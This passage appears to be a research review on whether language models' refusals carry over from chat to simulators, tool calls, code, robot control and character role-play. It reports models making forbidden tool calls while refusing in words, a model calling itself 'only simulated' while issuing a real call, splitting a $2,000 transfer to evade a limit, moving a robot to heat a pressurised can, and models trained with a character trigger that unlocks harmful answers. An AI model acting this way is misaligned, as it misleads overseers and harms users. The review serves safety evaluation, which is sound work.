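The team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 recorded situations, to compare models. A judge model compares each prediction with what the real environment returned and scores it for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.25. On terminals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.18, slightly above the Qwen model's 57.73. General-purpose models can therefore simulate environments about as well as a specialised one, and someone who uses them as simulators also gets their refusal training.

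A simulator can also be an agent that consults notes and updates a memory. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, Trace2Env, for cases where the original environment is no longer available but records of its use remain. Trace2Env compiles the records into a reference book of rules and examples. During a simulation, it also keeps a list of what is currently true, such as which files exist. If an agent deletes a file and tries to open it many steps later, the list helps the simulator return an error.

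The system prompt reverses the usual role of a chat assistant by telling the simulator that it is the environment and adding, "You are not the task agent and you do not help it". It also tells the simulator to reproduce the errors and failures that the real environment would produce.

Long and colleagues' experiments with ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, show why the instruction matters. In one task, an agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. It typed a command that the game does not support, which the real game answers with "Nothing happens." A language model simulating the game from an ordinary prompt replied that the box was now on the table. It kept to this mistake for the rest of the session and eventually declared the task complete. Trace2Env correctly reported that nothing had happened, and the agent looked up the right command and finished the task.

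Across 100 such tasks, agents succeeded 97% of the time in the ordinary simulation, but only 3% of the time when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game. With Trace2Env, the simulation was more accurate, and agents succeeded less often in it (88%) but almost as often in the real game (85%).

### When a refusal is a simulation error

The same reasoning applies to harmful commands. If an agent in a simulated terminal deletes a customer database, a faithful simulator shows that the database is gone and that later queries fail. If the simulator declines to continue, or reports that the system blocked the command, its output no longer matches a real terminal's. Developers who test the agent may then conclude that the machine has a protection it lacks. An agent trained in the simulation may never learn the command's consequences.

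Simulators make errors that look like refusals. According to *GlobeBench* (2026), simulators tested in another benchmark, EnvSimBench, invented rule violations and blocked actions that the real environment would have accepted. Safety training could cause this, but so could an ordinary mistake about the environment's rules. To find out which, a tester could compare harmful and harmless commands that are equally hard to simulate. If the simulator blocks mainly the harmful ones, safety training is the more likely cause.

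However, a simulator can be faithful without revealing everything. The judge in AgentWorldBench requires an exact match only for content that earlier events determine, such as the result of a calculation or the text of a file the agent wrote. For a file that supposedly existed before the session began, plausible content in the right format is enough. If someone asks a simulated terminal to open an imaginary file of weapon instructions, the simulator could show harmless text without losing accuracy, because there is no real file to match. Safety and accuracy conflict more when a program computes the forbidden content, as `print(7 * 13)` does.

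Simulators can also follow rules about withholding information. The Qwen Team gave its model the answer that a search agent was looking for and told it not to reveal the answer too early in the simulated search results. In its reasoning, the model checked whether a draft result would give the answer away. The rule resembles one a business might set, but the team trained the model on such instructions, so this example does not show that a rule for ordinary chat would carry over into a simulation.

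### Checking an action in simulation first

A simulated computer can also serve as a safety check. Before an agent runs a command on a real machine, a world model predicts the result, and the agent goes ahead only if the prediction looks acceptable. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* points out that this check can be no more reliable than the simulation.

Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, give an example in which the check fails:

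1. A script is meant to delete old build files from a folder called `bin` inside a software project. It finds the project through a variable, `$GITHUB_WORKSPACE`.
2. On GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, this variable contains the project's location. The world model simulates the script as if it were running there and predicts a harmless clean-up.
3. On the agent's real machine, the variable has no value. The shell replaces it with nothing, so the path to the project's `bin` folder becomes `/bin`, where Linux keeps essential system programs.
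4. The agent runs the script and deletes those programs.

Refusal training offers little protection here because the predicted result was harmless. The world model lacked a fact about the machine, and it could not have worked out that fact by reasoning better about the script.

Imgrund and colleagues argue that some limits apply to any world model, however well trained. For example, no model can predict the running time of every program, because Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. The models they tested were also poor at estimating running time. Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct result, 65,533, for a script that computes the Ackermann function, which grows very quickly. But it predicted that the script would finish within 30 seconds, and the script was still running after an hour. When the researchers repeated their tests with a one-hour limit,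 Qwen-AgentWorld and Code World Model both underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. A check that relied on such estimates could approve a script that ties up the machine indefinitely.

Another limit is non-determinism, where a program can give different results each time it runs, for instance because several processes compete to write to the same place. In one test, three processes each wrote a letter, and the real machine produced YXZ. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, the order in which the processes appeared in the script. A single prediction shows only one possible outcome, so it may miss a harmful one.

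Missing knowledge caused the accident with the `bin` folder, and it can mislead even a model with up-to-date training. The researchers tried a command with an option added in 2026. Both world models simulated the new option correctly, but the command failed on the real machine because it had an older version of the software.

To measure these weaknesses, Imgrund and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 700 short scripts designed to be difficult to predict. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen-AgentWorld model correctly predicted the exit code, which indicates whether a script succeeded, for 91% of the scripts, but the exact output for only 48%. Code World Model scored 77% and 23%. Always predicting success would have scored 87% on exit codes, because 612 of the scripts finished without an error.

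Both models were biased towards predicting success. Of the 13 scripts that ended in an error, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code for four and Code World Model for one. Another 75 scripts ran out of time or memory, and Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 49% of these correctly and Code World Model 1%. These are the cases a safety check most needs to catch. The researchers also showed that an attacker can cause wrong predictions, with a success rate of up to 95% for some kinds of script.

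The danger is still mostly prospective, since Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent that relies on a world model. For developers who want to build one, they recommend treating both the agent and the world model as untrusted. They also suggest several partial remedies:

- **Describe the real machine to the world model.** A list of the variables set on the agent's machine could have prevented the accident with the `bin` folder.
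- **Fix unpredictable values in advance.** The agent can look up the date or generate a random number before the simulation, provided that the real run then uses the same value.
- **Simulate the script several times.** Differences between the predictions can reveal that the result depends on chance, although language models are biased when they imitate randomness.
- **Limit the time and memory of the real run.** This works even if the prediction was wrong, but stopping a program halfway can leave the machine in an unexpected state.

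## Experiments that pose the same request as chat, code and tool call

To test whether safety behaviour carries over from chat to another setting, researchers give the same model one request in several forms. A request to read a patient's record without permission, for example, might appear as a chat question, a program or a tool call, in which the model uses outside software to carry out an action. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, and most compared chat with tool calls.

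### Why refusal rates are not enough

The same overall rates can occur whether or not a model's refusals in chat carry over to tool calls. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests in chat and answers the other 40. When it has tools, it makes a forbidden tool call for 30 of the same 100 requests. If those 30 are all among the 40 it answered in chat, every refusal carried over. If they are all among the 60 it refused, half of the refusals failed to carry over.

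Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, solve this problem with a measure they call conditioned divergence. They take only the requests that a model refused in chat and calculate how often the same model made an unsafe call for the matching tool version:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

If 12 of the 60 refused requests lead to an unsafe call, the conditioned divergence is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. The 40 requests that the model answered in chat do not affect the result.

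### Unsafe calls after refusals in chat

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request came as plain chat, with tools, and with tools and more pressure to comply. The system prompt was neutral, contained a safety reminder or encouraged the model to use its tools. The harmful prompts formed 384 matched triples, which the researchers ran on five open models.

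The models had five tools in each field, such as one for making wire transfers. The researchers defined 20 forbidden actions, one per tool. They recorded the models' calls without executing them, and a program checked every call against the forbidden actions. A call was unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected health information or left out a required approval. The same checks flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the tool runs on benign requests, so false alarms explain little of the result.

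The table gives the results under ordinary tool prompting, in percent. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe calls, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 41 |
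| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 14 |

All five models made fewer unsafe tool calls for the requests they had refused in chat than for the others, so some safety behaviour seems to have carried over, although the difference was small in Qwen. A high refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of safe actions. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's conditioned divergence was more than twice as high.

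Command R's low conditioned divergence is less reassuring, because a model that rarely acts will score low even if it chooses its actions poorly. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Extra pressure in the prompt raised the divergence to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered it in every model, though by very different amounts. Compared with the neutral system prompt, the divergence fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama, from 63% to 39% in Qwen, from 8% to 4% in Command R and from 25% to 23% in Mistral.

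In one case, Gemma declined to retrieve a restricted legal file and wrote that it had only simulated the tool call and would not execute it. But the log contained a complete call for privileged material, and a working application would have executed that call.

### The refusal signal inside the models

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' activations. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction from harmful and benign chat prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues had done. They then measured how strongly the activations pointed in that direction just before the model began its reply. This refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and showed no clear change in the fifth, Llama.

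A weak refusal signal predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.86. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that led to an unsafe call had a weaker refusal signal than a randomly chosen prompt that did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. An AUC of 0.8 is useful for flagging risky calls, but it would still leave many errors.

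The researchers tested whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls by setting it in each tool prompt to its value in the matching chat prompt. The table shows the percentage of previously unsafe calls that led to each outcome.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Prevented because the model made a safe call | Prevented because the model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90 | 3 | 87 |
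| Command R 7B | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 3 | 9 |

Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four models, mostly by stopping them from calling a tool at all. Gemma was the exception, but it made only about 40 unsafe calls in this test. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than which call it makes.

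The researchers also may not have isolated refusal in every model. When they removed the direction during ordinary chat, Command R, Mistral and Llama refused less often, as expected, but Qwen and Gemma refused more often. When they strengthened the signal in Qwen as much as they could while keeping its replies coherent, unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but tool use on benign requests also fell, from 66% to 48%.

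### Separating the tools from the wording

The tool prompts in this experiment often named a tool, whereas the chat prompts did not mention tools, so some of the divergence may come from the wording. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept each harmful request word for word and changed only the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the refusal rates of five of them, in percent.

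| Model | Chat | Instructions for an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little consistent effect on refusals. Refusals fell in all eight models when the tools were visible, even though the instructions asked for an answer in ordinary English. Refusals fell further when the instructions told the model to act. The models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present.

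Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to score the chat replies and a program to search the tool replies for harmful calls. They acknowledge that this difference may account for part of the gap. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) avoided this problem by having one judge model score both kinds of reply. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 94 fictional scenarios in which it could achieve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of its replies when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a tool call. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the form of the reply can matter even when the scenario stays the same.

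The fictional setting itself, by contrast, made the model more inclined to refuse than a bare statement of the same dilemma did. A frame does not necessarily weaken safety behaviour, so researchers need to test each kind of frame separately.

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested another version, in which the model had to find the relevant facts by searching a simulated mailbox. It took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, but in 84% it neither took that action nor refused. A tester who counted every run without harm as a refusal would have greatly overestimated the model's safety.

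### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also refuse in writing and make a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in six leading models from early 2026. They gave the models mock tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and analysed 17,420 interactions. Most of the harmful scenarios included an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

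Cartagena and Teixeira scored the written reply and the tool calls from the same interaction, with no separate chat run, although Gupta and colleagues describe the work as comparing a chat version and a tool version of each request. The results show whether a model's written reply agrees with its actions, but they cannot show whether a refusal in ordinary chat would carry over to tool calls.

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 interactions in which it refused in writing, or 79.3%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. When the system prompt contained a safety reminder instead, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

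These figures are harder to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the written reply that came after the tool calls, so a model might have retrieved the data and only then refused to pass it on. By the same scoring, a quiz assistant that was forbidden to run a program, ran it anyway and then withheld the 91 would count as a failure, although the contestant would learn nothing. Retrieving a private medical record, however, may itself be a violation.

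Claude also did well in large part because it seldom used tools. With the neutral system prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no calls in 74% of interactions. In interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

Recognising a risk did not always stop a model from acting. A keyword search suggested that in 222 of the 254 unsafe interactions the researchers examined, Claude had acknowledged the danger in its reasoning. In another case, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help bypass security, but then requested four secret credentials on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The controls blocked these requests, but the same reasoning would be unsafe on a system that relied on the model to refuse.

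*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found the same mismatch in seven smaller open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models could call a tool that fetched a web page relevant to a harmful request. When they called it for such a request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether training a model to refuse in text would also change its tool use. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary replies. None of these examples contained a tool call. The share of new harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8 points in Hermes 3 and 61.5 points in Mistral Nemo. All three models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of benign requests.

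This is direct evidence that refusal training can carry over to a form of request it did not include. The evidence is preliminary because Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once. The other four models lost too much of their normal tool use, or produced too much garbled output, for a fair comparison.

Nawal and colleagues also checked what the models wrote when they did not call the tool. When Mistral 7B did not call it for a harmful request, it still gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time. It had looked like the safest of the seven models because it called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests. A matched experiment therefore has to check both text and actions in every version.

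### A business rule with and without tools

These experiments mostly concern requests that refusal training might cover. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested a rule closer to the quiz company's in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They told Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B that no single bank transfer could exceed $1,000, and that splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit was also forbidden. Across 1,500 runs, the models received the same requests with and without a transfer tool.

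With the tool, Llama broke or tried to break the rule in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request. The rate was 63% even for the plainest requests. Mistral never broke the rule on the plainest requests, but did so in 76% of runs when the request was ambiguous. In one example, a model without tools declined to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool.

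According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the detailed results show this only for Llama. Mistral gave advice that broke the rule in 2% to 18% of runs for three of the five kinds of request. The comparison of actions is also uneven by design, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. Llama's results are still informative, because it never recommended breaking the rule in chat but often broke it when it had the tool.

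The title attributes this change to the tool's availability, but Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the design lacks a condition in which the model can see the tool but must reply in conversation. Without that condition, Yu and colleagues cannot separate the effect of seeing the tool from the effect of being able to use it.

### Writing code and controlling a robot

In 2024, researchers found that the safety training of chat models at the time generalised less well to requests written as code than to requests in ordinary language. *Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) found a related weakness when it gave six models ordinary programming tasks with an added instruction to use an offensive word as a name in the code. A safety reminder only partly reduced the problem. The test had no matching chat request, so it cannot show whether the models would have behaved differently outside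 code.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing chat, code and action directly. It tests seven models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The table gives the share of requests the models refused.

| Form of the request | Refused |
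|---|---|
| A user asks for instructions | 73% |
| The model learns that it controls a robot and has to write a plan | 84% |
| The model writes Python code to move the robot | 25% |
| The model sees camera images and moves the robot's grippers directly | 19% |

Refusals became rare only when the reply had to be code or movements. Telling the models that they controlled a robot did not make them less cautious. Lack of information does not explain the drop in refusals, because the models refused just 18% of the time even when they controlled the grippers and had a list of the objects.

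The table's figures for robot control come from a physics simulation, in which ordinary software calculates how the objects move. The result was similar on a physical robot, where six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but did not refuse in any of its trials on the physical robot.

The pattern had exceptions. Both Claude models accepted one task every time a user asked for it in chat, but it was the task that models refused most often when they controlled a robot. Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task and ran few trials for each combination of model and task, so the overall drop is more reliable than the result for any single task.

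The transcripts from the physical robot suggest a reason for the drop. Models tried to put the can on the burner in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models cited these dangers when asked in text. They may have focused on moving the object and not considered the consequences. A model focused on tracing a program might likewise overlook a harmful output, but this is speculation.

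### The missing test of simulated execution

In all of these experiments, the model either writes code or requests an action that software could carry out, so a difference in its behaviour between chat and tool calls is only weak evidence about simulated execution. For example, models refuse less often when they can see tools, but a model can simulate a program without any tools. Most of the matched experiments also used small or mid-sized open models. The robot experiment and *Mind the GAP* are the main exceptions, and neither tested simulated execution.

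As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to compare a model's refusals in chat with its refusals when it simulates running a program or emulates an interpreter. Research on models as simulators has concentrated on accuracy. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how reliably a language model can replace the software environment that an agent uses. *SoK* (2025) surveys decoy computers that use language models to imitate a command line and deceive attackers, and describes evaluations of their realism, accuracy and speed.

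The quiz rule offers a harmless way to fill this gap. A tester could write 200 multiplication questions and a short program for each that prints the answer. The model would have no code tool, so it would have to simulate the programs. The experiment would have four steps:

1. **Simulate the programs without a rule.** The tester keeps only the programs that the model gets right in several repeated runs, say 190. This removes most cases in which a later wrong answer would be a simple miscalculation.
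2. **Ask the questions directly, with the rule.** The system prompt tells the model never to reveal the answers. Suppose it withholds 180 of the 190.
3. **Simulate those 180 programs, with the rule.** Suppose the model reveals 63 answers.
4. **Ask the same 180 questions in different words, still with the rule.** Suppose the model reveals 9 answers.

The conditioned divergence for simulated programs would be 63 ÷ 180, or 35%. Rewording the chat question alone would give 9 ÷ 180, or 5%, because models do not always answer reworded questions the same way. The program form would therefore account for about 30 percentage points.

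The tester should also count open refusals separately from wrong answers. Of the 117 programs whose answers the model did not reveal, it might decline to give the output of 99 and print a wrong number for the other 18. The model simulated all 117 correctly without the rule, so it may have falsified those 18 outputs to comply. To measure spillover, the tester could add programs whose outputs the rule does not cover, and check whether the model declines to simulate them or gets them wrong more often than without the rule.

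The rule's wording can also affect the result, because a model might reasonably apply "never reveal the answers" to contestants' questions but not to programs. Half of the tests could state that the rule also covers simulated output. If the model stops revealing answers in those tests, the rule's unclear scope probably caused the failures in the others. If it still reveals them, that explanation is less likely.

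This experiment would measure obedience to a business rule. Researchers could study trained refusals without harmful material by adapting the method of Nawal and colleagues. They could train an open model to decline a set of multiplication questions in chat, with no programs in the training data, and then ask it to simulate programs that print the answers.

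## Experiments in which models play characters

Researchers have studied how models play characters far more than how they behave inside simulated programs. Most of these researchers want convincing characters for fiction and games, so they treat a villain who is too kind as a defect. Such a villain is a case of spillover, and may be evidence that the Assistant's training carries over into other characters.

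### Villains who come out too mild

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested 18 versions of leading chat models on characters from novels. They used another model to sort the characters by morality, then chose 800 for the test, 200 at each of four levels:

1. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*
2. Flawed but good characters, who mean well but may use questionable methods
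3. Egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm
4. Villains, who set out to hurt others, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon

Yi and colleagues began their prompt with "You are an expert actor, and you will now portray the character", then gave the character's name, a profile and a description of the scene. They chose this acting frame to distinguish poor portrayals from refusals to take part.

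A rating model then listed everything the character said, did or thought that did not fit the profile, and gave each fault a severity from 1 to 5. The character's score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the largest of them and T is the number of times the character spoke. In one scene, a manipulative queen called Maeve confronts a suspicious king called Erawan. In the version by GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, the rater found one fault in Maeve, with a severity of 4. If she spoke ten times, her score would be

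5 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 4.1

In Claude Opus 4.1's version, Maeve had faults of 5 and 3, which would give her 2.0 for the same number of turns.

The table shows the average scores, along with two checks that Yi and colleagues made.

| | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Prompt says "You are playing the role of" | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
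| Prompt says "You are the character of" | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Seven models without reasoning | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| The same seven with reasoning | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

The largest drop in score, 0.43, is between flawed but good characters and egoists. Villains score only 0.09 lower than egoists, so models seem to have more trouble portraying selfishness than going from selfishness to malice. The narrative perspective of the prompt makes almost no difference.

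Reasoning did not help on average, although it raised DeepSeek V3.1's villain score from 2.71 to 2.82 and lowered GLM-4.5's from 2.69 to 2.55. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) also found that step-by-step reasoning may reduce role-playing performance, so the problem is probably not specific to villains.

Models often replaced manipulation with crude aggression. In the original story, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan to get into his tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults, threats and shoving. Among villains, the traits with the highest average penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Some openly violent characters were much easier to play. Francis Begbie, the impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of 1.29.

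### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate, for models' poorer performance as villains. They point out that Claude models do well on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots, but ranked between 10th and 16th of the 18 models at playing villains. However, Claude Opus 4.1's score did not fall unusually far between paragons and villains. Without reasoning, it fell by 0.75, compared with 0.72 for xAI's Grok 4 Fast.

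The penalties for individual traits do not fit the explanation neatly either. Loyal paragons had a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), and there is no obvious reason why safety training would make a model play loyal characters badly. Manipulation may also be hard to write, because the character has to hide a goal from the other characters but not from the reader. Testing models on heroes who must deceive, such as spies, would help to distinguish a lack of skill from reluctance.

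Models may also imitate villains poorly because they have read about too few of them. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection Yi and colleagues drew their test from. But egoists made up 27.5% and paragons 23.6%, so if the collection is typical of fiction, scarcity does not explain why models score so much lower on egoists than on paragons.

The rater in Yi and colleagues' study was itself a language model and might have preferred kind characters, and they did not test any model before its safety training. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both problems. Jun, Choi and colleagues wrote profiles for 106 moral and 105 immoral characters and tested five open models. In scenes with three characters, all five models scored lower when two or three of the characters were immoral. Human raters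 found the same pattern in the two models they checked. On a five-point scale, they gave Mistral Small an average of 3.63 for moral characters and 3.39 for immoral ones.

Jun and colleagues also compared versions of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of its training. Its developers first trained it on example conversations. They then used preference training, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two replies, and finally trained it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The table shows how faithfully each version followed the character profiles, and its overall role-playing score.

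| Latest training stage | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | 15.88 | 13.44 | 19.70 | 15.37 |
| Preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 25.42 | 17.79 |
| Checkable tasks | 15.24 | 7.58 | 26.81 | 20.28 |

Preference training barely changed how faithfully the model played moral characters, but it nearly halved the model's fidelity to immoral ones. This is the best evidence for Yi and colleagues' explanation, although it comes from a single model family. It supports only part of the explanation, because immoral characters already scored lower overall before preference training. Even the earliest version was a chat model, and the example conversations it was trained on may have made it milder. Preference training also rewards helpfulness and style, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of safety training.

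In another test, Jun and colleagues rewrote moral characters as immoral ones. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 38.06 to 15.89, far below the 29.66 it scored with characters who were immoral from the start. The rewriting may therefore have produced more extreme or less coherent characters, and some of the drop may not be due to safety training.

Models also tend to make conventionally moral choices even when these conflict with a character's values. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Twelve of the 17 models chose the conventionally moral option more often than the one that matched the character's stated values. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the character's values in 13% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 59%.

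These choices are weaker evidence of poor acting than they might seem. Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o write each role a set of values that opposed the moral option, and some of those values may not fit the role well. For example, most readers would expect a compliance officer to report a problem.

### What the model contributes to a story

A low fidelity score does not show what the model would have done without the character's profile. To test this, *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed twenty English short stories from 2026 and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts with and without the characters' profiles. The researchers checked that none of the models recognised the stories or could recite how they continued.

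The researchers stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through and wrote a persona for each main character, covering traits, relationships, goals and memories. One model then played all the main characters, while other models described the world and decided when the story had ended. Nobody told the acting model where the plot should go. The researchers tested six models in the acting role, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, for a total of 240 replays.

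The researchers measured three things:

- **The story.** At five points, a judge model rated the mood, the intensity of the plot, the warmth of relationships and how close the central conflict was to being settled. It rated the author's own continuation in the same way.
- **The persona.** The researchers interviewed the characters during the story to check that they still knew who they were.
- **Individual choices.** The judge sorted actions into five steps: giving way, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing someone, and crossing a line through force, threats, theft or deception. It also decided which steps would fit the persona, without seeing what the character had done. The researchers then removed the persona, kept the story so far and had the model choose again.

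On average, each of the six models wrote replays that were darker, colder, less eventful and less resolved than the originals. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 authors had resolved the central conflict. In one original script, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses it.

The lack of resolution is the most consistent part of the result. The darker mood and colder relationships appeared mainly in replays of the Chinese scripts, which originally end happily, and by the last checkpoint those replays were more eventful than the originals. Some of the drift may also come from the simulation itself, because each replay had a limited number of rounds, and 12 to 23 of each model's 40 replays reached a limit while the story was still developing.

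Poor memory for the persona does not explain the drift. The characters' average interview scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100 and changed little over time. Zhang and colleagues also ran all forty stories with GPT-5.5 and no personas. These replays drifted the same way, and even further from the originals in intensity and resolution.

For individual choices, the researchers calculated two rates, using only characters that had passed the interviews:

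adherence = share of choices in which the action fits the persona

efficacy = share of choices in which the action fits the persona and differs from the choice made without it

Adherence was between 80% and 86%, but efficacy was only 7% to 18%. At about three-quarters of the decision points, the choice the model made without the persona already fitted the character. Characters' interviews did not predict how much difference a persona made. One character, Isolde, put her own supremacy above any moral limit and said so in every interview, but she backed away from a forceful action that her persona favoured. The model also backed away from that action without the persona.

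The next table groups the choices by the action that best fitted the persona and shows what the models did, in percent.

| Action that best fits the persona | Took it with the persona | Took it without the persona | Did something milder with the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | 67 | 59 | 0 |
| Holding back | 69 | 66 | 3 |
| Pressing on | 86 | 80 | 3 |
| Openly opposing | 85 | 70 | 8 |
| Crossing a line | 80 | 66 | 20 |

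Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. The last column seems to support this, but crossing a line is the most extreme option on the scale, so any other choice counts as milder. Models crossed the line in 80% of the cases where the persona favoured it, which is close to the rate for open opposition. Without the persona, they still crossed it in 66% of these cases, although the story may already have been heading that way by then. The models were therefore somewhat cautious but did not usually prevent characters from doing wrong.

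A chat model keeps all its post-training when the persona is removed, so the experiment can show that a tendency comes from the model, but not whether safety training or something else caused it.

### Characters that weaken or strengthen safety

Further training can make a model's safety depend on which character is active. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two open chat models to behave as a malicious, flattering or fabricating character under certain conditions and as a normal assistant otherwise. When the character was inactive, the models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. When it was active, they gave usable harmful answers to between just under half and nearly all of the requests, depending on the model and the character.

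The original models did much better, with usable harmful content in at most 1% of their replies when Su and colleagues gave them prompts designed to suit the same characters. For these prompts, the models' safety behaviour carried over until the extra training removed it. The result comes from two fairly small models that had no further safety training afterwards. Even so, a company that trains an assistant to speak as a particular character should test its refusals while that character is active, because an ordinary chat test could miss the failure.

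Playing a character can also change a model's behaviour without extra training. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, found that models are more sycophantic when they play more agreeable personas. A role can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a system that assigns social roles such as mother or judge. The system cut DeepSeek-V3's unsafe outputs on one benchmark from 81.4% to 3.6%, but it also used critics with roles of their own to improve the answers, so the model's initial role may account for only part of the reduction.

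### Why manner and harm need separate scores

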